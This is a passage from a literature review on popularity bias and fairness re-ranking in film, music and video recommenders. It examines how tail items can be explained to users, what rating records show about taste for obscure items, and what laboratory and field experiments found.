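| No reason | The title, under "Recommended for you" | The film is one of A's five best matches | At least six films scored higher |
| Personal reason | "Because you liked *Manchester by the Sea*" | A's taste earned the film its place | The quota, without which the film would not be there |
| Item features | "A quiet family drama set in a fishing village" | What the film is like | Why it is on the list |
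| Fairness disclosure | "We keep places in this list for films that few people have seen" | A rule earned the film its place | Why the system picked this little-known film over others |

The personal reason is partly true. The quota required a tail film, and FA\*IR takes the highest-scoring one left, so A's predicted taste determined which film it was. A's liking for *Manchester by the Sea* may explain why this film was chosen over other tail films, but it can't explain why it was chosen over a head film that scored 0.86.

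A counterfactual method such as ACCENT would not find the missing cause, because it looks for past choices that kept an item's score above a rival's, and this film's score was already below its rival's. Deleting *Manchester by the Sea* from A's history might bring in a different tail film, but the quota would still reserve two of the five places. Lowering the quota to p = 0.5 would bring back the film that scored 0.86. The counterfactual that explains the recommendation is therefore a change to the operator's setting, which is not in A's history.

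Even if thousands of ratings showed that 0.62 was exactly right for A, the film would still have its place because of the rule.

The description of the film's features is accurate however the film reached the list, because it gives no reason for the recommendation. The same description would mislead A under the heading "Why you're seeing this", which would imply that those features were the reason.

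The disclosure gives the cause that the other three options omit, but it is true only of items the re-ranker moved. User B's two tail films ranked second and fourth on score alone, so the same notice on B's list would be false. The service therefore needs to record which items the re-ranker moved instead of labelling every tail item. The notice could also combine the two causes: "We keep places for little-known films, and picked this one because you liked *Manchester by the Sea*." Even that version omits that the system expected A to prefer another film.

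A tail item is easier to explain when the fairness rule uses the user's history. Under Calibrated Popularity with λ at 0.9, the version of user A whose past choices were 40% tail items got two tail films in five places because of those choices. A service could give that user a personal and faithful reason: "Two in five of the films you choose are little-known, so we included some here." But Calibrated Popularity doesn't guarantee suppliers any exposure, so a platform that wants a fixed share of exposure for tail items can't always rely on it.

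### Systems that combine fairness with explanation

Ge and colleagues point out that an explanation may be meant for users, for designers debugging a system, or for policymakers. The few systems that combine fairness and explanation are designed for different audiences, and most aren't meant to tell a viewer why a tail item has appeared.

Fu and colleagues (2020) designed a system to improve fairness between users. They split Amazon shoppers in four product categories into the 5% who bought the most and the remaining 95%, and found that the less active group got less accurate recommendations and less varied explanation paths. A shopper with few purchases has few links in the graph, much like a product with few buyers. Their re-ranker works on paths that an existing model has found. It selects items to maximise predicted relevance while limiting the gap between the two groups in accuracy and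 variety, with variety measured as the chance that two randomly drawn paths are of different types.

On the clothing data, the re-ranker raised one existing model's ranking accuracy for less active shoppers from 2.79% to 3.09% and lowered it for active shoppers from 4.20% to 3.32%. The explanations are meant for shoppers, but Fu and colleagues evaluated them only with offline tests and an illustrated case. The method sets no target for tail items.

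*Counterfactual Explanation for Fairness in Recommendation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) covers tail items, but its explanations mainly help developers diagnose a model. Its method, CFairER, treats the 20% of items with the most interactions as the head. It searches for the smallest set of user or item attributes that would narrow the gap in exposure between head and tail if the system treated those attributes differently. In the paper's invented example, a user's gender is enough to account for the gap, so the explanation leaves out her country and a product discount.

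Wang and colleagues tested whether such explanations were faithful by removing the attributes the explanations named and recomputing the recommendations. If the model had relied on those attributes, exposure should shift. On Yelp business listings, removing the top 20 attributes left head items with 13.0% of the places, compared with 18.7% after removing random attributes and 14.2% with an earlier explanation method. On film and music data, the earlier method reduced the head's share slightly more than theirs did. The researchers ran no test with users, and they kept only users and items with at least ten interactions, which excluded the items that are hardest to explain.

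A master's thesis from Tampere in Finland comes closest to user A's situation. Peteti (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Reranking and LLM-Assisted Explanations for Recommender Systems*, used an algorithm called SAR to pick candidate films from MovieLens, re-ranked them by popularity and novelty, and then had a language model describe the final recommendations to viewers in plain language. Re-ranking lowered accuracy: MAP@10, which measures how well a ten-film list ranks relevant films near the top, fell 24%, from 0.2447 to 0.1865. The long-tail ratio rose from 0.0030 to 0.0259. If that ratio is the share of recommended places, the new figure is about one tail film in every four lists of ten. The share of the catalogue that the system recommended also rose, from 13.4% to 19.1%.

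Peteti concludes that the explanations improve transparency, but the thesis's summary of its findings cites no test with viewers. The explanations also may not reflect why a film was recommended, because the language model writes them after the re-ranker has finished. Unless its prompt records what the re-ranker did, the model can give only a plausible reason based on the viewer's history or the film's features. The explanations are also for MovieLens films, which some large models have largely memorised.

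Spotify has tried giving one reason for a group of items instead of a separate reason for each. *Contextualizing Spotify's Audiobook List Recommendations with Descriptive Shelves* (2025) describes rows of audiobooks under themes such as "Uplifting Women's Fiction", which the system selects to match each listener's interests. A language model adds labels to every book's catalogue data, using categories designed for audiobooks, and the system builds the shelves from these labels. A book can get a label without having any listeners, so a little-known title can share a shelf and a reason with a bestseller. The theme is also part of why the book was recommended, because its label put it on that shelf. If a quota reserved some of the shelf for tail titles, the theme would still be true but would no longer be the whole reason.

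Unlike the other three systems, the shelves were tested in the field with real users, and engagement and audiobook discovery increased. But the shelves changed both the selection of books and the way Spotify presented them, so the gains can't be credited to the themes alone. Spotify's stated aims were exploration and variety, and the tests did not examine how listeners respond to a book that a fairness rule places on the shelf.

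## What records of viewing, listening and rating show about taste for tail items

### Double jeopardy

In 1963 the sociologist William McPhee argued that few people know obscure products and that those who do tend not to like them much, a pattern he called double jeopardy. Someone who comes across an obscure book has usually read many others and often prefers the famous ones, while people who read little stick to bestsellers. McPhee considered settings with fewer than a dozen alternatives. If the same holds for catalogues of thousands, a tail item that a fairness rule adds to a list will, on average, please people less than the head item it replaces.

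Elberse (2008), in *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?*, tested this on six months of rentals from Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-post service with nearly 16,000 titles. She sorted the titles into ten equal groups by popularity. About 91% of customers had rented from the top group and 11% from the bottom group. More popular groups had higher average ratings, as McPhee predicted, but the averages all lay between 2.9 and 3.5, a difference of at most 0.6 points.

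Customers who tried the most obscure titles were the heaviest users, renting 50 DVDs each on average, compared with 20 for customers who rented from the top group. But only 8% of these heavy users' rentals came from the bottom group, while 34% came from the top. Elberse concluded that obscure titles have no separate audience and are rented by people who watch so much that they end up trying some. She also considered whether heavy viewers are harsher critics in general. That can't explain the gap in ratings, because they gave obscure titles especially low ratings but hits especially high ones.

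Her music data come from Rhapsody, a subscription service with over a million tracks, where the top 10% of tracks drew 78% of plays and the top 1% drew 32%. Subscribers paid a fixed fee, so trying an obscure song cost them nothing extra. But plays show what people chose, not how much they enjoyed it, and the ratings she reports cover only DVDs. Her conclusion that people don't treasure obscure books, films and songs therefore goes beyond her evidence.

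In *Is Tom Cruise Threatened?*, Tan and Netessine used a much larger record of about 100 million ratings that 480,000 Netflix users gave to 17,770 titles. They analyzed the ratings from 2001 to 2005, comparing each user's average rating in a month with the average popularity rank of the films rated. An average rating one star higher was associated with films about 11% more popular. They interpreted this as evidence that popular films generally satisfy people better.

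The comparison is indirect because it links two monthly averages rather than comparing the same person's ratings of hits and obscure films. The statistical model gives each user a separate baseline, which removes lasting differences between generous and harsh raters. Tan and Netessine still warn that people who watch popular films may rate everything higher.

In the same data, whether users seem to have moved towards the tail or towards hits depends on how a tail item is defined. The median film that an average user rated ranked just below 350th in popularity at the start of the period and below 850th by the end. But the number of films in circulation grew even faster, so as a share of the catalogue the median film moved from the top 10% to the top 6%. In an earlier version of the paper, Tan and Netessine report that the top 20% of films drew 86% of demand in 2000 and 90% in 2005.

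### Nearly everyone likes something in the tail

Most people could love a few tail films even if tail films have a low average rating. In *Anatomy of the Long Tail*, Goel, Broder and colleagues (2010) counted how many people ever choose or enjoy tail items. They defined these as items a large shop would not stock, meaning films outside the 3,000 most popular or songs outside the 50,000 most popular.

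| | Netflix | Yahoo! Music |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all ratings that went to the shop's stock | 87% | 66% |
| Users who rated nothing outside it | 11% | 5% |
| Users with at least 90% of their ratings inside it | 63% | 32% |
| Users who gave four or five stars to something outside it | 85% | 91% |
| Users with at least 10% of their highly rated items outside it | 32% | 56% |

The 85% overstates how much the tail matters to people, because the average Netflix user in the data had rated about 230 films and needed to like only one from outside the top 3,000 to be counted. The last row is a better guide. By that measure, the tail matters a good deal to a third of film viewers and more than half of music listeners.

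Goel and colleagues agree with Elberse that the average rating of films rises with popularity. Among songs, however, the most obscure got the highest ratings, the biggest hits scored slightly lower, and those in between scored lowest. Double jeopardy therefore seems to hold for films but not for these songs.

Neither result extends far into the tail. The music data excluded songs with fewer than 20 ratings. Films outside the top 3,000 averaged almost 900 ratings each, and songs outside the top 50,000 averaged about 390. Films with only a few ratings, for which a recommender has the least data, hardly affect these numbers.

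### A model in which nobody has a taste for the tail

People might rate tail items only because there are so many of them. To test this, Goel and colleagues built a null model, which simulates the data that would result if nobody particularly preferred hits or obscure items. Each simulated user rates a realistic number of different items, picked at random with probability proportional to their popularity.

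Under this model, every Netflix pick has about a 13% chance of falling outside the top 3,000. Someone who rates 20 films has a roughly even chance of having at least 90% of them in the top 3,000. For someone who rates 200, that chance falls to about one in eight, because they would need 20 or fewer tail films when the expected number is about 26. Across all Netflix users, the model predicted that 14% would have at least 90% of their ratings in the top 3,000, but the real figure was 63%. For music, the model predicted almost nobody, and the real figure was 32%.

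The model fails because people differ in how often they choose popular items. Many users choose hits even more often than popularity alone would suggest, so others must choose tail items more often than it would suggest. Light users tended to choose popular items, while heavy users chose more from the tail. The typical song rated by people with about 3,000 ratings ranked around 35,000th in popularity, compared with 17,000th for people with about 500 ratings. But among individuals, the amount a person consumed was only weakly correlated with how obscure their choices were (0.2 for films and 0.1 for music).

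A uniform quota such as FA\*IR's rests on the same assumption about users as the null model. Judging by the 63%, such a quota would probably give many people more obscure films than they have ever chosen.

Goel and colleagues discuss the objection that people may have joined Netflix because shops frustrated them, and that its recommender may have pushed them towards obscure films they wouldn't otherwise have wanted. They reply that the same pattern appears in web searches and browsing, where selection and recommendation matter little. This supports the view that wide-ranging interests are normal, but it is weaker evidence about enjoyment, because a rare search usually serves a need the person already had, and a recommended film doesn't.

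### Users with niche tastes get the worst predictions

Newer work suggests that heavy users' interest in tail items is more than incidental. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) defines niche users as those who choose items that are, on average, less popular than the median user's. In widely used public datasets, it finds a statistically significant group of users who are both niche and very active, and significantly fewer very active users among those with mainstream tastes. Part of this pattern may arise because anyone who watches enough films runs out of hits. Goel and colleagues' null model allows for that, and they still found that heavy users chose tail items more often than it predicted.

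These users give a recommender a lot of data but get less accurate predictions. In *Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems*, Kowald and Lacic (2022) took 3,000 users from each of four datasets covering music, films, books and anime. They split each set into thirds by how much the users favoured popular items, then trained four algorithms and measured the average gap between predicted and real ratings. The group least interested in popular items had the largest gap in all 16 combinations of dataset and algorithm. With user-based filtering on MovieLens, predictions for this group were off by an average of 0.80 stars, compared with 0.72 for the group that most favoured popular items. On BookCrossing, which uses a ten-point scale, the gaps were 1.40 and 1.21 points.

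The differences are modest but consistent. In all four datasets, the people who favoured less popular items also tended to have the longest histories. A long history helps less when few other people have rated the same things. Their ratings may also be harder to predict. Tan and Netessine found that users whose ratings varied most were drawn to both the biggest hits and the most obscure films.

A follow-up, *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025), tested two algorithms on three datasets. Recommendations for the niche group matched users' past choices least well. They were also more popular than the items in those users' histories by the widest margin, except on Last.fm, where people play the same artists repeatedly and the measure ignores repeats.

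Poor recommendations may drive away users with niche tastes. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* lists weaker satisfaction and retention among the harms of popularity bias. *Stay or Stray* (2026) analyses about 410 million interactions and counts a user as lost after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the users who mostly chose niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. Users who left had also tended to click further down the list, possibly because what they wanted was rarely at the top. The data are observational, so niche users may simply be quicker to leave any service. Still, recommending more tail items could improve the service for them.

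### What offline tests report

In 2026 Raj and colleagues compared several ways of promoting less popular items in an offline test. They hid the last film each MovieLens user had chosen and counted how often it appeared among ten recommendations. Head films were the 20% of titles that drew 80% of interactions.

| Method | How it works | Hit rate overall | Hit rate when the hidden film was a head film | Hit rate when it was a tail film |
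|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Plain recommender | 6.07% | 8.22% | 2.51% |
| FA\*IR | Quotas in the finished list | 5.50% | 7.10% | 2.85% |
| CPFair | Re-ranking for fairness to both users and suppliers | 5.65% | 7.30% | 2.90% |
| Inverse propensity scoring | More weight on unpopular items in training | 5.85% | 7.60% | 2.95% |
| Raj and colleagues' method | User profiles rebuilt with more weight on obscure choices | 8.01% | 10.23% | 4.37% |

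FA\*IR lowered the overall hit rate by 9%, which means about six fewer users in every thousand found their film on the list. It found tail films more often and head films less often, and there were more head films to find. Raj and colleagues also report a fairness score, which rose from 0.278 to 0.495 under FA\*IR and to 0.612 under their own method. But the score measures how evenly exposure is spread over 18 film genres, so it doesn't show how many places tail films gained. Peteti's thesis measures both effects and reports a large loss of accuracy for a small gain in tail places.

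Most of the gain in the last row comes from an existing method that rebuilds user profiles without any fairness rule. Raj and colleagues built on that method, which reached 7.63% on its own, and their fairness additions account for the rest. The paper's results on BookCrossing, a much sparser set of book ratings, are harder to use because the new method's overall score is lower than both its head score and its tail score, which is impossible if the overall score averages the two. FA\*IR and CPFair lost accuracy on BookCrossing even for tail books.

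*MGDiff* (2026), which tests a recommender on toy and beauty products, also reports gains in both fairness and accuracy. Its model recommended less popular products than competing models did, covered more of the catalogue, placed more tail products in its top 20 and was the most accurate for users who mostly choose tail items. Like the last row of the table, this compares one model with others. Both results suggest that a better model can be fairer and more accurate than a worse one, but neither shows what happens when the better model must give up places to meet a quota.

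The fairness results also need careful interpretation. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) examined the existing measures of how evenly individual items get exposure and found limitations in all of them. Some of these limitations can make scores hard or impossible to interpret or to compare between recommenders.

### What simulated users can and can't show

A simulation replaces real people with rules for how they choose, so researchers can study months of feedback without a live service. However, its conclusions about taste depend on those rules.

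In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) tested whether fairness re-ranking keeps working as the system retrains on its own results. They ran eight personalised algorithms on four datasets and combined some of the algorithms with two re-rankers, one that favours tail items and one that matches recommendations to the popularity of the items in each user's history. On MovieLens, both re-rankers kept reducing popularity bias through all 50 rounds, though only strong settings had a notable effect. On the sparser Epinions data, the effect was often small.

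In each round, every simulated user picked one of 30 recommended items at random and gave it a rating close to 4, whether it was a tail item or a hit. The simulation can therefore show how exposure develops over time, but not whether tail items make real users less satisfied. Holzleitner and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores differences in how individuals choose and rate.

Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation*, start from the opposite assumption, that users dislike abrupt changes. A service that inserts tail items straight after a run of hits, they argue, puts people off. Their system tries to bring users round gradually, using two programs that learn by trial and error:

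1. The first program sets a target, a point in the space of items that represents an imaginary tail item. It earns credit when users respond well over the next few steps and when the items shown are unpopular.
2. The second program picks real items near the target. It earns credit when the user likes the item and when the user's estimated taste moves closer to the target.

The researchers tested the system on simulated users built from logs of short videos, with sessions capped at 30 or 50 videos. On KuaiRec, one of two datasets, the system's sessions averaged 27.8 videos under the 30-video cap. Its total reward, the researchers' measure of long-term satisfaction, was 30.0 in those sessions, against 17.4 for the next-best method. Exposure was still extremely unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.982, against 0.990 to 0.997 for the other methods.

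Much of this success follows from a rule about when users leave. A simulated user quits after the system shows three videos in a row from the most popular 20%. Under this rule, any recommender that favours hits loses its audience, even if users enjoy the hits. On KuaiRand, the other dataset, a competing method trained on past logs earned a higher reward per video than Xia and colleagues' method, 0.42 against 0.36, but its sessions ended after about four videos. Most of the Quickflix customers in Elberse's data would also have left early, since those who rented from the top tenth of titles took 61% of their rentals from it. The researchers tried limits from two to six popular videos in a row and their method stayed ahead, but every version assumes that people tire of popularity itself.

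The claim that users' preferences move also follows partly from how the simulation is designed. The system estimates a user's taste from their most recent interactions, so the estimate shifts towards the tail once a simulated user has watched a few tail videos. This does not show whether a real person would come to like such videos.

Other simulations use language models to play the users. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these models can favor well-known items over personally relevant ones, whatever profile they are told to adopt. Simulations with this bias would understate real interest in the tail. Better profiles reduced the problem on a set of beauty products.

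In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (2026), artificial users tried to get a recommender to show them tail items. The best strategy found some faster during the first 20 rounds, but after 40 rounds every strategy had retrieved few, and the advantage over acting at random was small. Because the recommender was the obstacle in this study, even when a user wants tail items, the logs may show little evidence of that preference.

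*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) points to the same gap from the supplier's side. It gave one make-up remover slightly more exposure, in the first two rounds only. The product got more likes than in an otherwise identical run without the boost, and the difference kept growing after the boost ended. If real users behave this way, the number of people who like an item depends partly on early luck.

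### People can only rate what they came across

Every record of ratings or plays has gaps, and the gaps aren't random. People rate what a service showed them or what they looked for, and both favour popular items. Suppose someone would enjoy ten films, five hits and five obscure ones, but has come across only four of the hits and one of the obscure films. An offline test checks recommendations against those five. A recommender that suggests the five hits gets four right, and one that suggests the five obscure films gets one right, though the person would have enjoyed both lists equally.

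The effect appears in Raj and colleagues' MovieLens test. Their head and tail scores imply that about 62% of the hidden films were head films, although these make up only 20% of the catalogue. A list of only tail films would therefore have failed the test for most users, however good the films were. Some of FA\*IR's 9% loss comes from the test itself, but the data can't show how much.

*The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026) makes a similar point with an experiment on ratings. Popular items usually have both many ratings and high ratings. The researchers changed the high ratings of the most popular items to low ones, without changing the number of ratings, and retrained the recommenders. Accuracy fell and exposure became more even. The researchers note that the lower accuracy may not mean worse recommendations, because the choices used to measure accuracy were biased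 towards popular items.

Ratings are biased in the other direction. People who rate an obscure song have often looked for it, perhaps because they already like the artist, so a listener who got the song through a quota might like it less than they did. This bias weakens the Yahoo! Music result, in which the most obscure songs got the highest ratings. It strengthens the evidence for double jeopardy in films, because obscure films got lower ratings even though the people rating them had mostly chosen to watch them.

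Inverse propensity scoring tries to correct for differences in exposure by giving more weight to choices of items that fewer people saw. If half of all users saw a hit and one in a hundred saw an obscure film, each choice of the obscure film counts 50 times as much. But logs often don't record who saw what, and the version that Raj and colleagues tested uses an item's popularity in place of its exposure. That treats every unpopular item as one that people never had the chance to choose, when some are unpopular because people saw them and didn't choose them.

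A better remedy is to show people items they didn't choose, as live trials do. The KuaiRec data come close to this. In the part that Xia and colleagues used for testing, 1,411 people had recorded interactions with 99.6% of 3,327 videos. KuaiRand includes videos that the service showed to users at random. Researchers could use both datasets to compare how people respond to popular and obscure videos when exposure is equal, though a poor short video wastes far less time than a poor film. Xia and colleagues used both datasets to build simulated users who leave when they see too many popular videos.

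## Experiments that put more tail items in front of people

Ungruh and colleagues ran the most direct laboratory test of the taste claim. They used FA\*IR, the quota method, to fill most of a music list with tail songs, then asked listeners what they thought of the list.

### Forty Spotify users and three lists of songs

Between August 2023 and January 2024, the researchers recruited 40 Spotify users, with an average age of 27, through mailing lists. Spotify let outside software see only 50 favourite songs per user, so the researchers repeatedly fed those songs into Spotify's own recommendation tool and treated the recommended songs as part of each person's taste. The resulting profiles averaged 1,122 songs.

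The researchers trained RankALS, the matrix factorisation algorithm, on the listening records of 117,337 people and used it to rank songs for each participant. They made three lists of 25 songs from each ranking. One was the unchanged top 25, one came from FA\*IR, and one came from Calibrated Popularity, which copies the mix of popular and obscure songs in the person's profile.

| | Head | Mid | Tail | Average listeners per song in the dataset |
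|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' profiles | 13% | 51% | 36% | 688 |
| Unchanged list | 6% | 94% | 0% | 661 |
| Calibrated Popularity | 14% | 58% | 28% | 604 |
| FA\*IR | 10% | 18% | 81% | 179 |

The printed shares for FA\*IR add up to 109%. The head share is probably a misprint for 1%, since the paper also says that FA\*IR removed most of the head songs. The researchers set both corrections close to full strength so that people might notice the difference.

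Each participant went through the three lists in random order. From each list they picked five songs they might add to their own playlists, with previews, titles, artists and cover art to help them. Then they rated the list, the five songs and the usefulness of the system.

The listeners' ratings barely differed between the three lists. The p-value, which is the probability of differences at least this large if the lists were equally good, was .73 for satisfaction with the list, .69 for satisfaction with the chosen songs and .76 for the usefulness of the system. The choice of list accounted for about half a percent of the variation in each score. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Music Recommender Systems* (Ungruh, 2023), the master's thesis on the same project, also tested the methods offline. In those tests FA\*IR performed worse than the uncorrected algorithm and matched people's listening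 histories less well, but this loss did not show up in the listeners' ratings.

### Less familiar, more to discover

People rated the FA\*IR songs as less popular and less familiar than those on the unchanged list, while the Calibrated Popularity list seemed no different to them. The Calibrated Popularity list shared roughly 16 of its 25 songs with the unchanged list, whereas the FA\*IR list shared fewer than six on average.

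To find out why satisfaction held steady, Ungruh and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how people's answers depend on one another. Familiar songs raised people's opinion of a list's quality and their satisfaction with it, which put the less familiar FA\*IR list at a disadvantage. But familiarity also reduced discovery, the feeling that a list helps someone find new music and broaden or deepen their taste. Discovery was the strongest predictor of quality and satisfaction, and the only significant predictor of how useful people found the system. The FA\*IR list's gains from discovery roughly offset its losses from being less familiar.

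This explanation is less certain than the main result. The researchers controlled which list people saw, but not how much discovery they felt. The links from familiarity and discovery to satisfaction are correlations between each person's answers to a single questionnaire, and someone who enjoyed a session may score everything highly. The discovery questions also failed a check on whether they measured something distinct from the other questions, so the results may overstate discovery's influence.

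Unfamiliarity has looked worse for films than for music. In *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues (2014) asked MovieLens users to compare lists from three common algorithms and say which they would rather use. Satisfaction fell as lists seemed more novel and rose as they seemed more diverse. Those users had to judge unknown films without watching them, whereas a listener can tell from a short preview whether an unknown song appeals.

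The task in the music study probably also favoured discovery, because it asked people to look for songs to keep. Someone who wants background music while working may prefer songs they know. In *The Moderating Effect of Active Engagement on Appreciation of Popularity*, Graus and Ferwerda (2021) made playlists of popular or less popular tracks based on what each participant played most. Their results depended on how much people invest in enjoying music. For less engaged listeners, familiar tracks limited discovery, and the most attractive lists balanced familiar songs with ones that refined their taste. Highly engaged listeners could use even familiar music to explore further. The 40 participants in the later study scored near the middle for engagement and were too few to analyse in groups.

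### What the null result can support

The published statistics (2 and 117 degrees of freedom) imply that the test treated the 120 sessions as ratings from 120 different people. A test suited to the design would compare each person's three answers with one another, which removes the difference between generous and harsh raters. The researchers apparently used a test that makes real differences harder to detect, but this probably changed little here. The better test would find a significant difference in satisfaction with the lists only if each person's three scores had a correlation of about 0.9, which is implausible for lists this different.

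The small sample matters more, because even with 120 independent ratings, such a test would miss a difference that statisticians conventionally call medium-sized about one time in three. The study makes a very large drop in satisfaction unlikely, but it could have missed a modest one.

The study also had no mainstream users, the people most likely to object to tail songs. The researchers defined mainstream users as the 20% with the highest share of head songs in their history. Of the 40 participants, 21 had mixed tastes and 19 had niche ones. Tail songs made up 36% of their profiles, compared with 20% in the wider dataset. Recommenders tend to serve such listeners less accurately, so they may have had less to lose from being shown more tail songs.

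The unchanged lists contained hardly any hits either, so the experiment compared tail songs with moderately popular ones. The popularity counts stopped in March 2020, at least three years before the sessions. Some songs in the "tail" may have found a large audience since then, and newer songs couldn't appear at all.

### Whether people notice popularity

A fairness correction could leave satisfaction unchanged because nobody notices it. In a 2023 study by Ferwerda and colleagues, 170 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rarely noticed popularity bias in lists from several music recommenders, according to *Computational Versus Perceived Popularity Miscalibration in Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Escobedo and colleagues, 2023). Lesota, Escobedo and colleagues asked a related question and got a different answer.

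In one experiment, 56 people each received five personalised lists of ten songs, showing only titles and artists. They rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

| How the list was made | It matches my preferences | It contains a lot of popular items | It contains a lot of unpopular items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear method, which learns how well one song predicts another | 4.00 | 3.80 | 2.34 |
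| Item-based filtering | 3.98 | 3.45 | 2.71 |
| Variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct listening histories | 3.82 | 4.30 | 1.95 |
| Most popular songs in the person's five main genres | 3.77 | 4.14 | 2.21 |
| Least popular songs in the same genres | 2.54 | 2.09 | 3.82 |

Participants could tell the lists apart by popularity. The first four did not differ significantly in how well they matched participants' preferences, but the list of least popular songs matched clearly worse. This is only weak evidence for the taste claim, because the list was a poor stand-in for fairness re-ranking. Unlike FA\*IR, it ignored predicted relevance and took the most obscure songs in a genre. Participants also didn't have to listen to the songs, and only 11 of the 56 recognised at least half the songs on every such list they rated, so most were judging unfamiliar names.

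Lesota and colleagues calculated how far each list departed from the person's usual mix of popular and unpopular songs, using the same kind of measure that Calibrated Popularity tries to reduce. They included only the 35 people who knew enough of the songs, and left out the least popular lists. The measure correlated with people's sense that a list held a lot of popular items (0.44) but had almost no relation to whether the list matched their preferences (0.03). A re-ranker could therefore bring a list closer to someone's usual popularity mix without making them like it more, as happened with Calibrated Popularity in the experiment with 40 listeners.

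### Four weeks of unfamiliar music

A single session can't show whether people come to like unfamiliar music. For *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2024) recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew little about electronic music. They followed the participants for twelve weeks and analysed answers from the 94 who took part often enough.

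For the middle four weeks, participants heard a three-minute mix of four electronic tracks every weekday. One group's 20 mixes came from 20 genres, while the other group heard only trance, a fast and danceable style. The researchers removed both the best-known and the most obscure tracks, so the experiment tested unfamiliar music of moderate popularity and provides little evidence about the far tail.

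After each mix, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks in their own time, without pay. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened it, compared with nine in the trance group, and the playlists got 11.5 views compared with 3.5. Yet the varied group liked its mixes slightly less, a difference that wasn't significant. Some of its members opened the playlist even after the sessions the group disliked most. In both groups, people tended to like mixes that sounded familiar.

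Attitudes changed less. The share of the varied group who said they would be open to an hour of electronic music at least once a week rose from 73% before the study to 86% at the end, and in the trance group it rose from 76% to 82%. But the increase was statistically weak after the four weeks of listening (p = .10) and weaker a month later (p = .16), and the two groups didn't differ significantly at the end. Both groups listened to electronic music, so the study can't separate the effect of listening from the effect of answering the same questions six times. People who disliked the music may also have dropped out. The study gives little support to simulations that assume recommendations steadily pull users' tastes towards the tail.

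### The TV 2 field test

Klimashevskaia and colleagues tested Calibrated Popularity on the film recommendations of TV 2's streaming service in Norway. Half the users kept the existing recommendations, and the other half got re-ranked ones. They measured the click-through rate, the share of times that showing the row of recommended films led to a click.

A short trial run showed that the usual laboratory settings didn't work. The researchers had re-ranked ten films and counted the most popular 20% of the catalogue as head items. The re-ranker mostly replaced films near the end of the row, and few people scrolled that far. Televisions and computers showed six to eight films at once, and phones showed three to five. With so many films in the head, most users also appeared to prefer popular films, and fewer than 30% of the treated group got any change in their recommendations. The researchers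 then re-ranked only the first five places and reduced the head to 5% of films.

The main test had three phases, each with more than 60,000 impressions and user interactions.

| Dates | What the treated group got | Control clicks | Treated clicks | Relative change | Published p (one-tailed) | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2022 to 19 January 2023 | Calibrated Popularity, head = top 5% | 24.87% | 25.18% | +1.25% | .06 | .12 |
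| 19 January to 23 February 2023 | Calibrated Popularity, head = top 2.5% | 18.91% | 18.12% | −4.18% | .05 | .11 |
| 1 to 29 March 2023 | Tail films picked at random | 22.59% | 23.10% | +2.25% | .02 | .03 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's test statistics. A one-tailed test covers a difference in only one direction, which the researcher should choose beforehand, and its p-value is half that of a two-tailed test, which covers both directions. Klimashevskaia and colleagues expected that clicks might fall, but they report small p-values for two rises and a fall. With a two-tailed test, only the random phase has a p-value below the usual threshold of .05.

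The second phase's fall of 0.79 percentage points is the largest gap of the three, yet its p-value is higher than that of the 0.51-point gap in March. If the phases were of similar size, the fall should also be the most statistically significant result. The researchers take it as a warning that too low a threshold can put users off. A lower threshold shrinks the head, so more of a user's history counts as obscure and the re-ranker adds more obscure films to match.

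The rise in March is the most surprising result, because Calibrated Popularity picks the tail films with the best predicted relevance, yet random picks did at least as well. The relevance scores for tail films may have carried little information. The researchers also suggest that viewers were curious about titles they hadn't seen before. Curiosity would explain the December result too, and it might fade as the titles became familiar. The phases are hard to compare because they ran at different times of year. The control group's click-through rate varied between 18.9% and 24.9%, far more than any treatment changed it.

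The researchers also counted how many different films each group saw in its recommendations and how many it watched.

| Phase | Shown to control group | Shown to treated group | Watched by control group | Watched by treated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,038 | 2,682 | 2,545 | 2,884 |
| 2 | 2,860 | 2,242 | 2,540 | 2,954 |
| 3 | 2,625 | 2,542 | 2,492 | 2,960 |

A method meant to bring more of the catalogue into view showed people fewer distinct films than the control group saw in every phase. The researchers suggest that the control group scrolled further along the row in search of something to watch. The treated group watched 13% to 19% more distinct titles, but these counts probably include films that people found elsewhere, because the group watched more titles than it was shown. Neither table gives the share of exposure that went to tail films, so it isn't clear how much their suppliers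 gained.

### Slots for new and little-known videos

The largest field experiments come from video platforms, which usually test fresh and tail items together. These tests are only partly about the tail, because a fresh item is just a recent one, and it may come from a famous creator and become a hit within a day.

*Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a month-long trial at Google on a platform with billions of users. The treated group had one place reserved for a video that was either recent or had few positive reactions. One model shortlisted 50 such videos by comparing their content with what the user had watched. A quick scorer narrowed these to ten, favouring videos that had done well so far, with some randomness for videos that had little data. The platform's main ranking model chose one of the ten. Once enough people had watched a video, it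 was no longer eligible for the reserved place and competed with everything else.

A trial that split only the users would miss the benefit to creators, because a video that got its start in one group would then appear in the other. The researchers therefore split the videos too, and each group saw only its own share of the catalogue. With the reserved place, positive reactions to fresh videos rose by 2.52%, and time spent on videos from small creators rose by 5.5%. Creators in the treated half also uploaded more than those in the other half, and the gap widened during the month. Total time on the platform fell by 0.12%, a loss the researchers considered worthwhile.

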